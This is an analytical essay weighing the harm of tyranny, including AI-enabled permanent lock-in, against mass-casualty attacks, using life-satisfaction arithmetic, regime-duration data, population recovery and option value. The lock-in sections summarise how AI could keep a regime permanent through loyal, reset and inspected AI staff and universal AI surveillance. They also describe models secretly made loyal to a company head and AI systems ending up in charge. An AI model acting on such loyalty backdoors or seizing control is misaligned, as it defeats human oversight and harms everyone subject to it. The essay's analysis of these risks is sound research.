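The welfare loss at which a world tyranny would be as bad as the death of everyone alive lies within the range of estimates for repression, so either could be worse. If the tyranny kept everyone's life satisfaction one point lower, the loss would be 8 trillion WELLBYs, compared with 1.4 trillion for the deaths. The figure for the deaths excludes people who would have been born. Including a thousand years of their lives raises the loss from extinction to 40 trillion, which the tyranny could match only by lowering the average life to the neutral point.

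The deaths a regime causes should be added to the harm from its repression. A one-country tyranny that killed at Rummel's middle Soviet rate would cause 210 million deaths in a century, a further loss of 37 billion WELLBYs. It would then match the catastrophic attack if repression kept life satisfaction 2.1 points lower, instead of 2.8.

The table's assumption of 35 years of life lost per death may also be wrong. Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans alive in the 2030s will have about 14.6 billion years of life left between them, roughly 44 each. A pathogen that killed people of all ages equally would therefore take more years per death than the table assumes, and one that killed mainly old people would take far fewer.

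Valuing the harms in money ranks them in the same order as a loss of one point a year does. The later experiment took the average American income as $6,000 a month, so 119 percent of it is about $86,000 a year. For 500 million people that comes to $43 trillion a year, and the tyranny's total would pass the severe attack's $118 trillion within three years. After a century it would reach $4.3 quadrillion, less than half of the catastrophic attack's $9.4 quadrillion. These sums overstate the tyranny's harm relative to the attacks, because the value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay, while the price of elections is based on what they would demand as compensation, and nobody on an average income could pay $86,000 a year.

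### Adaptation and hidden opinions

If the subjects of a dictatorship come to expect little and report that they are satisfied, the one-point loss in life satisfaction may disappear within a generation, while the world tyranny lasts about forty. An economist who takes reported life satisfaction at face value has to accept that the repression is then no longer doing harm. Anyone who thinks freedom matters apart from how people feel will disagree.

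City dwellers in China place a low value on elections, which may mean that people don't miss what they have never had. But in the working-paper version of their study, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found that people who had lived under communist regimes were less willing than others to give up rights. This suggests some of the apparent contentment under repression reflects ignorance of the alternative, or caution.

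Respondents' caution is a problem for all of these surveys. People can hide their opinions more easily when choosing between imaginary societies than when answering a direct question, but a Chinese respondent still knows what the question is about. Alsan and colleagues left some questions about democracy out of their Chinese survey because they were too sensitive. The evidence is most distorted under the regimes where it matters most, and the distortion probably makes repression look less harmful than it is.

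### What an attack costs the survivors

The figures for the attacks understate their severity because they count only the people who die. Grief adds relatively little. If five people mourn each victim and each loses one point for two years, the cost of a death rises by 10 WELLBYs, or 6 percent. Fear can add much more because it affects everyone. If 8 billion people lost a tenth of a point for two years, the loss would be 1.6 billion WELLBYs, nearly as much as the loss from all the deaths in the severe attack.

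The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that such spillovers are large. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that it would cost the United States $16 trillion, made when forecasters expected 625,000 American deaths. Even at $11.8 million each, those deaths account for less than half of the total. Doubling the severe attack's cost to allow for spillovers would still leave it far below the one-country tyranny's cost at any loss above 0.07 points a year. Doubling the catastrophic attack's cost would make it greater than the one-country tyranny's unless repression took more than 5 points from every subject.

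### Whether later years count for less

American agencies discount future costs and benefits by between 2 and 7 percent for each year of delay. At 3 percent, everything after the first couple of centuries counts for almost nothing, and the loss from the world tyranny falls from 8 trillion WELLBYs to about 270 billion. The loss from the deaths of everyone alive falls only from 1.4 trillion to 860 billion, because the lost years all come soon, so the deaths become the larger loss.

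Officials justify these rates partly by the return that money could earn elsewhere and partly by people's impatience. Neither is a good reason to give less weight to the suffering of someone born in 2400. Discounting welfare anyway would remove most of the world tyranny's harm from the comparison.

### Adding small losses to many people

The tyranny's total is large because it adds up a modest loss over fifty billion years of life. Many philosophers reject this kind of addition, holding that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. If living under repression is like having a headache, the total of fifty billion WELLBYs doesn't show that the tyranny is worse than a mass-casualty attack.

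One reply is that people routinely make this trade. Everyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a tiny risk of death for a small pleasure. When enough people do it, some of them die, and few of us think they should all have stayed at home. Economists use the same reasoning to calculate the value of a statistical life, adding up small payments from thousands of people to put a price on one death. But the drivers each accept a risk to themselves, whereas the critics object to imposing a death on one person for the sake of small benefits to others.

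A better reply is that the losses are not small. Many people would spend their whole lives under a regime that lasts a century. A subject who loses one point a year for 70 years loses 70 WELLBYs, which is 40 percent of what a victim of the attack loses. Some philosophers hold a middle position in which lesser harms count only if they are serious enough to compare with the greatest one, and a loss of that size would presumably qualify. At a tenth of a point a year, the lifetime loss is 7 WELLBYs, or less than a year and a half of good life, and whether that qualifies is much harder to judge. The claim that a world tyranny in which each person loses 0.02 points a year outweighs 800 million deaths depends on adding up lifetime losses worth about three months of life each, so anyone who refuses to add up trivial harms can reject it.

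The average also hides how a regime distributes the harm. If one subject in a hundred is in a prison camp and loses all 5 points, while the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 0.05 points. A regime under which every subject loses 0.05 points has the same WELLBY total, but most people would consider the regime with the camps far worse and would find its victims much easier to compare with the dead.

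## How long a tyranny could last and how well societies recover from mass death

The harm from a tyranny grows with its length. The comparison so far has assumed that a one-country tyranny lasts a century and a world tyranny a thousand years, though few modern dictatorships have lasted even one century. It has also left open how long the survivors of an attack would need to rebuild. Historical evidence on both questions is fairly good for ordinary dictatorships and ordinary disasters, but much weaker for regimes run by AI or the collapse of an industrial civilisation.

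### How long dictatorships have lasted

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) dated the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They treat a regime as over when a different group takes power, even if the new group is just as dictatorial. By that measure, the median regime lasted 14 years. Military juntas lasted eight years, as did personalist regimes, in which one man rules without a strong party or officer corps to restrain him.

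People can go without freedom for much longer than one regime lasts. The Shah's fall in 1979 replaced one Iranian autocracy with another, and more than half of the autocracies that have fallen since the Second World War gave way to new ones. Counting the years until a country becomes democratic raises the median duration to 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers define democracy.

Authoritarian regimes that began in violent social revolution last longest, according to *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, which covers every authoritarian regime between 1900 and 2015. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, by Levitsky and Way, found that 71 percent of revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of the rest. Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionary wars destroy rival centres of power and leave behind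 a united party and a loyal army. The Soviet state lasted 74 years, and North Korea has lasted since 1948. A ruler who took power in an AI-enabled coup would have no revolution behind him, so AI would have to supply the loyalty that a revolutionary war usually creates.

A thousand years is a different matter. Monarchies were the most durable type of regime in the data of Geddes and colleagues, and about 2 percent of them failed each year. If a regime has the same chance *h* of failing every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is

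(1 − *h*)^*t*.

At a failure rate of 2 percent a year, half of all regimes fall within 34 years, 13 percent reach a century, and about two in a billion reach a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a century requires a rate of 0.7 percent a year, about a third of the monarchies' rate. An even chance of lasting a thousand years requires about 0.07 percent a year, and a million years requires less than one in a million a year. The one-country tyranny is therefore a modest extrapolation from known regimes, but the world tyranny would need something to remove the usual causes of failure almost completely.

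### What brought them down

80,000 Hours groups those causes into outside powers, internal resistance and succession after a leader's death. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after 12 years and also defeated Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge.

Internal threats to regimes have mostly come from people close to power. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) sorts the endings of more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 into 14 kinds. Coups were the most common, followed by changes steered by the rulers themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Popular uprisings ended fewer regimes than wars between states.

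The natural death of a leader comes last in their ranking, but this is compatible with the importance Caplan gives to succession. Communist rule outlasted both Stalin and Mao in a milder form, so succession matters more for how harsh a regime remains than for whether it survives. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who have written about permanent regimes, cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing old age would keep the average dictator in office for only four more years, because most dictators lose power to rivals first.

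Some of these dangers have already receded. About 20 percent of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, but Djuve and colleagues find relatively few breakdowns since 1995. They also find that coups have declined rapidly in recent decades, and that regimes with high incomes and fast economic growth are less likely to fall. A ruler whose country grew rich from AI would therefore be safer even before he used AI for repression.

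### The case that AI could make a regime permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument for permanence. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to do this, and they don't estimate how likely it is.

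Their argument begins with how a ruler's goal could be preserved. He can leave written instructions, but they won't cover questions he never thought of. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would say about a new technology. A digital copy of the ruler's brain, or an AI that had spent years learning exactly what he wanted, could answer such questions.

Computers can also keep such a mind from decaying. If each copy of a file has a 1 percent chance of corruption between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that most copies are corrupt is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about one in two billion with eleven. A fire or an earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

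The next requirement is a staff that carries out the goal. Human officials have ambitions and fears of their own, but Finnveden and colleagues think developers could eventually build AI systems with fewer competing motives, test them in thousands of simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. A dominant institution would have an easier time making AI systems loyal. Human-level systems would be enough, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid everyone else from building faster systems.

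Even a loyal system might change as it learns. Error correction protects stored data, but it can't prevent a change of mind that results from correct reasoning about new facts. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a trusted state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and compare their verdicts. It could ban any line of argument that kept changing the verdicts. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

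Finally, nobody must be able to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which it might have if most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. Since AI systems would do all the essential work, it would keep running even if a pandemic killed its subjects. They suggest that it could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people at that price would cost roughly $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a 300-fold fall would cut this to about $2.3 trillion, or 2 percent of world output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons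 of mass destruction or a rival power.

The authors are most confident that a civilisation could store its goals and resist disruption, and less confident that it could keep AI systems loyal and prevent drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could stagnate. The same methods could protect a democracy or a bill of rights, so a world that used them might not be a tyranny.

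### Where the argument could fail

The AI's loyalty to the ruler is the weakest step in the argument. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people currently know less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about controlling one another. A ruler would also be under pressure, relying on whatever systems he had when he took power, and might not have decades to test them. If he lost control of them, his subjects wouldn't necessarily be free. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves the control problem before such AI is everywhere, the AI systems will probably end up in charge.

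A ruler who wants to use AI to lock in his power may not be able to trust the models he buys. In a 2025 scenario from Forethought, an AI company secretly makes its models loyal to the company's head, using the same techniques that would make a lock-in possible. A dictator who bought those models would have an army loyal to somebody else. Unless he could inspect them better than the people who made them, he would have good reason not to hand his armed forces over to them, and would go on needing soldiers who might disobey him.

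Storing a goal preserves its wording better than its meaning. For example, an AI ordered to protect the nation would have to decide who belongs to it after three centuries of migration. Different copies of the AI could reach different answers while all remaining faithful to the original order. The institution can avoid this problem by banning change, but a society that bans new technology will fall behind any rival that doesn't, so the ban only works if there are no serious rivals.

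In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the spread of farming as an example of what competition can do. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they won the fights over land and their way of life spread, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Assadi argues that for anyone to choose the long-run future, there probably has to be a world government, very strong cooperation between states, or such an advantage for defenders that each state can ignore the others. If each of these has a 50% chance of happening when the others fail, there is a one in eight chance that competition shapes the future instead.

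This is a serious objection to a permanent world tyranny, because no government has ever ruled the world. It is weaker against a tyranny in one country. If defence is much easier than attack, a dictator can repress his own people while neighbouring countries flourish. Amodei (2026) describes an example in which several powers each repress their own populations, which requires no agreement between them. Competition might not help the subjects either, because a regime forced to change by pressure from its neighbours could just as easily become more ruthless as more free.

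Rulers may also quarrel among themselves. In Geddes and colleagues' data, military juntas, where several officers share power, failed at a rate of about 13 percent a year, more than six times the rate for monarchies. Replacing soldiers with AI-controlled machines could remove the danger that the army will support one faction, but the factions would still compete over who commands the machines. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly build an AI that enforces a compromise between them. That may work, but each rival would have to trust the engineers who build it.

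They also point out that a regime doesn't need to be permanent from the start. It could secure enough stability for a few decades and then extend it. This makes lock-in easier to begin, but leaves the regime exposed to ordinary dangers in the meantime. If the risk of failure stayed at 2 percent a year for the first fifty years, only 36 percent of regimes seeking permanence would survive that period.

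### What surveillance does for rulers now

The best direct evidence on AI and political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

That evidence covers protests in particular places, under a national government that was not close to falling. Rulers have lost power to coups more often than to uprisings, so a tool that discourages protest does not address the main threat to them, which comes from generals and ministers who may control the surveillance system themselves.

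Repression can also degrade the information that surveillance depends on. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that frightened people hide their opinions, leaving AI with little to learn from. He trained AI censors on Chinese data and found that they became less accurate as the amount of earlier censorship rose. The problem was worst in a crisis, when people suddenly began to say what they thought. Data from freer countries made the censors more accurate, but a world tyranny would have no freer countries to learn from. Yang's systems classified text, so his result is weaker evidence about the much more capable AI in the lock-in argument, which might avoid this weakness by questioning people at length or inferring their views from everything they do.

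### Regrowing a population

A disaster is recoverable if society can later regain its former condition and prospects. The population can return to its earlier size, even though the people who died cannot be replaced.

Populations took centuries to recover from the Black Death. England had nearly 5 million people before the plague and about 2 million a century later, and it did not return to its old level until the seventeenth century, mainly because the plague kept coming back. Europe lost at least a third of its people, but its civilisation survived, including its kingdoms, universities and church. English labourers' real wages roughly doubled by the middle of the fifteenth century because land was plentiful and workers were scarce.

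Regions devastated by war have recovered faster. The German lands lost perhaps a fifth to a third of their population in the Thirty Years' War and needed two or three generations to regain it. Belarus lost about a quarter of its people in the Second World War and was back at its pre-war population by the early 1970s. But Belarus was part of a large industrial state and received machinery and fuel from elsewhere, and such outside help might not exist after a worldwide attack.

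If an attack kills a share *f* of the population, which then grows at a rate *g* each year, the population returns to its old size after

*t* = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Share killed | At 1 percent growth | At 0.5 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 800 (severe attack) | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 1 in 10 (catastrophic attack) | 11 years | 21 years |
| Half | 70 years | 140 years |
| 99 in 100 | 460 years | 920 years |

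These figures assume that growth continues, and it probably won't. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would rise from about 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. If the survivors of an attack today followed the same path in proportion to their numbers, the population would recover from a loss of one person in ten in about thirteen years, but would then peak at 9.3 billion. After a loss of more than a fifth, it would never return to its present size. After an attack in the 2090s, when the population would already be shrinking, it would not regrow unless people started having more children.

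However, a society can shrink without being ruined. Many countries will have fewer people in 2100 than they do now, and this is not usually considered a catastrophe. Recovery depends less on how many people survive than on whether they can keep farms, power stations and hospitals working.

### Recovery from collapse

Medieval villages grew most of their own food, but a modern city depends on electricity, fertiliser and deliveries from thousands of miles away. If enough of the people who run these systems died or refused to go to work, far more people might die of hunger than of the disease. At least since industrialisation, countries have never all lost a tenth of their populations at once, so nobody knows how well the systems would keep working.

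In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died. The 80 million survivors would outnumber the human population at the time farming began, and they would inherit tools, libraries and crops that earlier people spent thousands of years breeding. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests people would reinvent it if they had to. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so a second one is less certain. MacAskill worries in particular that little coal would be left near the surface.

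Recovery from mass death, even where possible, would be slow and could take more than a thousand years. Before 1700 the world's population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year. At 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,600 years to make up a loss of 99 percent. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height and a few tens of thousands in the early Middle Ages, and no European city reached a million again until London did around 1800.

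Some societies never recovered. Perhaps nine-tenths of the people of the Americas died in the century or so after 1492, from European diseases, war and forced labour. The Aztec and Inca states did not come back because the Spanish conquered them during the epidemics. An outside power could not take over in the same way if the whole world were struck at once.

### How far permanence separates the two

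A tyranny can be brief and an attack could do permanent damage, which reverses the usual picture. The Khmer Rouge fell in under four years, and Cambodia's population passed its earlier level during the 1980s, although the country then spent decades under another authoritarian leader. An engineered pathogen that brought down the world economy might leave survivors who never industrialised again.

Permanence does not affect the comparison between the smaller cases, because neither the tyranny nor the population loss is permanent. A one-country tyranny ends after a century, and the world's population returns to its earlier size within weeks of a severe attack.

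For larger tyrannies and attacks, the comparison depends on how often each outcome becomes permanent. Suppose one world tyranny in a hundred lasts a million years and the rest last fifty years. The average length is then about 10,000 years, and more than 99 percent of that comes from the single exception. The same is true of catastrophic attacks if a small proportion cause a collapse from which society never recovers. Someone who thinks one world tyranny in a hundred would be permanent, but only one catastrophic attack in a thousand, should give permanence ten times as much weight for the tyranny.

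Nobody has good evidence for either proportion, but there is a reason to think the tyranny's is higher. After an attack, nearly all the survivors would want to rebuild, and they could try again if they failed. A locked-in regime would have capable AI systems working constantly to prevent any change, and if its opponents failed once early on, they might never get another chance. This reasoning applies only to a regime that has already eliminated its rivals and found a way to keep its machines loyal, which no regime has yet done.

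## The value of keeping the future open

A permanent tyranny harms its subjects every year, and it also takes away everyone's chance to discover and correct important mistakes. Several philosophers who study global catastrophes think the loss of that chance would make such a tyranny worse than a catastrophe that killed more people but from which humanity recovered.

### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. A global danger is endurable if humanity could recover from it or find a way to cope, and terminal if it could not. Bostrom calls global, terminal dangers existential risks, whose outcomes would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom considers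 a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years extremely horrible, but neither is an existential catastrophe by this definition because humanity could eventually recover.

World tyranny appears twice on Bostrom's list of existential risks. In one version, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, uses advanced surveillance to prevent revolt, and stops technological progress for good. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and chooses its goals. Civilisation then becomes immensely powerful but does only a small part of the good it could have done. He also lists an engineered virus among the ways humanity could suddenly die out.

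Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides existential catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity gets stuck: a world without people, a world whose civilisation has collapsed and cannot be rebuilt, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord explained that permanence matters so much because humanity has mostly learned by trial and error. People see how bad things have become, work out what went wrong and find the will to change it, but after an existential catastrophe they would have no chance to apply what they had learned.

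Of the five cases, only extinction is certain to be an existential catastrophe. The one-country tyranny is not an existential catastrophe, because it ends after a century and the other 7.5 billion people can go on learning in the meantime. The two attacks are not existential catastrophes either if the survivors rebuild. The world tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if humanity has permanently lost most of its potential by the time the regime falls. Ord's reason for fearing lock-in therefore applies to far fewer tyrannies than most people have in mind.

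The definition also does not show that a permanent loss of potential is worse than 800 million deaths. One argument that it is worse depends on the huge number of people who might live in the future, and therefore on what we owe to people who may never exist. Another depends only on the likelihood that we are making serious moral mistakes.

### Mistakes that nobody has noticed yet

According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all believed it could not be changed. That began to shift in the late 1780s, when a small group of activists in London started campaigning against the trade. Parliament banned it in 1807 and ended slavery in most of the empire in the 1830s.

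MacAskill makes abolition a central example in *What We Owe the Future*. The people who accepted slavery were often confident and, by the standards of their time, decent, yet they could not see their mistake. Our own confidence is therefore poor evidence that we are not making one as bad. If a well-meaning British government could have made its values permanent in 1750, it would have made slavery permanent too. A government that did so today would entrench whatever we are getting wrong.

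Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could end this kind of correction by preserving a ruler's aims after his death. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that it could also stop values from changing between generations. Until now, children have never inherited their parents' exact values, but future rulers might design their subjects. If most new minds were AI systems, and parents or governments could also choose children's preferences, everyone might sincerely support the regime, and the regime would not need to watch them.

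The EA Forum's article on dystopias, which follows Ord, distinguishes those that a few people impose on the rest from those most inhabitants want. The second kind would show little harm in death counts or life-satisfaction surveys. The case against it would rest on goods that its inhabitants could no longer discover or want.

Even without tyranny, people could voluntarily give up the ability to correct their mistakes. MacAskill imagines believers altering their own minds so that no evidence could ever change their faith, and others facing social pressure to do the same with approved opinions.

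### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the idea for decisions about nature, such as whether a government should dam a wild valley. On today's best estimates the dam may be worth slightly more than the valley, but in ten years biologists may find that the valley is worth far more than anyone thought. The government can use that discovery only if it hasn't already built the dam. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the possibility of learning gives preservation an extra value, and Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines this value as that of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting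 gives people a chance to learn. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

To apply this to political orders, let 100 stand for the value of a century of life as the world now lives it. Suppose a ruler could lock in an order exactly that good. Suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that free debate and experiment would find an order worth 200 a century, and a 70 percent chance that they would find nothing better, in which case people would keep the present one. The expected value of staying open is

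0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130,

so locking in forgoes 30 a century.

The loss exists even if the present order is the best choice on current evidence. Suppose the untried alternative is worth 200 if it works but only 40 if it doesn't. Switching without knowing which has an expected value of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 40 = 88, which is less than the present order's 100. Someone who had to choose permanently today should therefore keep the present order. But someone who can first find out whether the alternative works can expect 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130, so learning before committing is worth 30.

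A real tyranny would probably also make life worse than it is now. The earlier guess for a harsh regime was a one-point loss of life satisfaction. A life rated 7 is 5 points above a neutral point of 2, so losing one point removes a fifth of that margin, or 20 a century, in addition to the 30.

The deaths in an attack can be measured on the same scale. A century of such lives for 8 billion people comes to 4 trillion WELLBYs. The catastrophic attack, which kills 800 million people, causes a loss of 140 billion WELLBYs, or 3.5 on a scale where the century is worth 100. An expected loss of 30 a century exceeds this after about twelve years. If 200 is too optimistic, the conclusion hardly changes. Life satisfaction cannot rise above 10, so a world with the same population could be worth at most 160. A 30 percent chance of reaching that is worth 18 a century, which exceeds the loss from the attack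 after about nineteen years.

These results depend heavily on the 30 percent figure, which is only an illustration. They also assume that an open society can only stay as it is or improve. If it had a chance *q* of ruining itself, leaving an order worth nothing, the expected value of staying open would fall to 130 − 100*q*. Above a 30 percent chance of ruin, the lock-in would have the higher expected value. Rulers have often justified repression by claiming that freedom leads to disaster. The arithmetic allows for that argument, but they would have to show that ruin is likely and that their own order would prevent it.

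### Present deaths and distant gains

Discounting removed most of the world tyranny's harm in the earlier WELLBY comparison, and it also shrinks the gains from keeping the future open. Suppose the better order would arrive after a century and then last forever, adding 0.3 a year in expectation. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, that gain is worth only about 0.5 today. The attack's harm also shrinks, because its victims lose years spread over several decades, but only from 3.5 to about 2, so the attack is worse. At 1 percent, the forgone gain is worth about 11 and the attack's harm is about 3, so the lock-in is worse.

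The best reason to discount future welfare is that humanity might die out first. But even a 10 percent chance of extinction per century amounts to only about 0.1 percent a year. Anyone who discounts future welfare at 3 percent a year must therefore think that people matter less because they live later, or that we owe more to people alive now.

Many people think we owe more to the living than to future people, and this view is more plausible than giving future people less weight simply because of when they live. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, defines strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on such a view would impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical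 care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley think forcing it on them would be morally objectionable.

They dispute the claim that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument from lock-in does not depend on that claim, since the people born under a permanent tyranny will exist and will live worse lives than they could have. But it can lead to equally extreme conclusions. A loss of 30 per century for a million years adds up to 300,000, about 86,000 times the loss from the catastrophic attack. Someone who only compared totals would accept 800 million certain deaths to remove a 1-in-80,000 chance of such a regime. Few people would agree to that, and refusing seems reasonable when the estimate of the distant loss is so uncertain.

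The harm from an attack would also fall much more on people we can identify than the harm from a lock-in would. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if a global catastrophe in 2035 were prevented, about 80 percent of the American years of life saved would belong to people already alive in 2025. Nearly everyone a thousand-year lock-in would harm has not yet been born.

### Whether anyone can predict such a distant loss

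One objection to trying to shape the long-term future is that most effects of what people do now will fade or become unpredictable within a few centuries. MacAskill replies that past instability doesn't guarantee future instability, since a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but always settles in one slot. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022), a critique of the book, identifies three contentious claims behind this image: that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity.

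It is uncertain how far AI can make a political order permanent. If it can, the objection that effects fade over time does not apply to a lock-in. It is also uncertain what an open future would have contained. Nobody in 1750 could have estimated the chance that Britain would abolish slavery within a century, and nobody now can say whether the chance of a much better order is 30 percent or 3 percent. At 3 percent, the expected loss is 3 units a century, and a lock-in would have to last more than a century to match the loss from the catastrophic attack.

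### Whether moral progress is real and will continue

The argument for openness requires only that people who had heard the evidence, including the testimony of those an arrangement harms, would sometimes choose differently. For example, many British readers changed their minds about slavery after former slaves published accounts of what had been done to them. A sceptic can say that every society judges the past by its own standards, so the past always looks like a climb towards the present, as it did to the Victorians. That is a good reason to doubt that later views are always better, but the argument does not depend on their always being better.

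MacAskill himself thinks abolition was far from inevitable. That makes a lock-in look more dangerous, because mistakes may not correct themselves, but it also makes an open future less attractive. A century after Britain freed its slaves, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were forcing millions of people to work in camps. *q* should include the chance of such reversals, which could cancel much of the gain for a society with no safeguards.

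There is also a dispute about what caused abolition. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill for singling out the Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay without mentioning Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. On this reading, slavery was ended more by revolution, war and payments to slaveowners than by moral persuasion. If so, a lock-in would block progress even if it allowed debate, because no one could rebel against the ruler, defeat him in a war or buy him out. Critics of MacAskill's history therefore have even more reason than he does to fear a regime that nobody can remove.

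Progress may also need particular institutions. Reason's review *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* notes that the recent gains in health, wealth and morals came only after the spread of free speech, secure property, religious tolerance and the rule of law. An open future in which most people live under censorship will produce fewer discoveries, so keeping it open is less valuable. It could still have some value, because progress can spread from a few places to the rest of the world, as the campaign against the slave trade did.

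### Locking in good values

Some lock-ins might be good. Most people would be glad to make a ban on slavery permanent, and the methods that could keep an AI loyal to a dictator could also keep one loyal to a constitution. MacAskill compares consulting the original copy of such an AI to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant. But Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped write protected the slave trade until 1808, so an AI that enforced the founders' intentions would have been a disaster for enslaved people.

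A safer plan is to make permanent only the conditions for correcting mistakes, such as free speech and the right to leave. MacAskill calls the goal a morally exploratory world. But this is not neutral either, because someone who believes that God has already revealed how people should live sees no chance of finding something better, so option value is worth nothing to them. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Crooked Timber, 2023) criticizes longtermists for being too insensitive to people who seriously disagree with them about ends and means. The complaint is fair, but protecting exploration leaves the believer free to keep believing and persuading others, whereas locking in one creed would silence everyone else.

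The severity of a lock-in also depends on the standard of comparison. The EA Forum's article points out that a world in which everyone permanently lived as well as today's richest people could count as a dystopia for a classical utilitarian, who wants to maximize total happiness, because almost all the attainable happiness would be missing. Few others would call such a world worse than 800 million deaths. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rejects the assumption that futures divide into the nearly best and the nearly worthless. If the paper is right, a lock-in can lose a tenth of the future's possible value or nine-tenths of it, so calling it an existential catastrophe doesn't tell us how severe it is.

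### What the dead lose

A recoverable attack leaves options open only to the survivors, so it is misleading to say that it leaves all options open. Everyone who dies in the attack loses every option they had. People living under tyranny lose many options, but they can usually still fall in love, raise children and change their minds in private.

A mass-casualty attack can also close off some possible futures for everyone. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critique of Bostrom, argues that those who commit genocide try to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human. An attack that killed 10 million people spread across the world would remove very few. If the 10 million were all the speakers of a language or all the followers of a religion, the loss would be as irreversible as anything a tyrant could do, even though the world's population would recover within weeks. Bostrom's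 grid lists genocide as a terminal harm, but only a local one.

Deaths can also deprive the survivors of future discoveries. Twelve men founded the London committee against the slave trade in 1787. If an attack had killed one person in ten at random beforehand, the chance that all twelve survived would have been 28 percent. Others might have taken their places, but that is uncertain if abolition was as contingent as MacAskill believes. Still, most of humanity would have lived and kept the power to try again, which a permanent regime would deny to everyone.

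### Counting only the next hundred years

Many people and nearly all governments plan no more than a century ahead. The table compares the losses over a century with those over a thousand years, on the scale where a century of the present world is worth 100. A comfortable lock-in leaves life as good as now but prevents improvement. A harsh one also prevents improvement, and it lowers each subject's life satisfaction by one point. Both are worldwide and last a thousand years. An open society would have had a 30 percent chance of finding an order worth 200.

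| Outcome | Loss in the next 100 years | Loss over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic attack, full recovery | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One-country tyranny, harsh, 100 years | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Comfortable world lock-in, better order due after 50 years | 15 | 285 |
| Comfortable world lock-in, better order due after 100 years | 0 | 270 |
| Harsh world tyranny, better order due after 100 years | 20 | 470 |

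The attack is worse than a comfortable lock-in if we count only the next century, because the lock-in does its harm later, but the lock-in is worse if we count the next thousand years. The harsh world tyranny is worse than the attack over either period, because its subjects suffer from the start.

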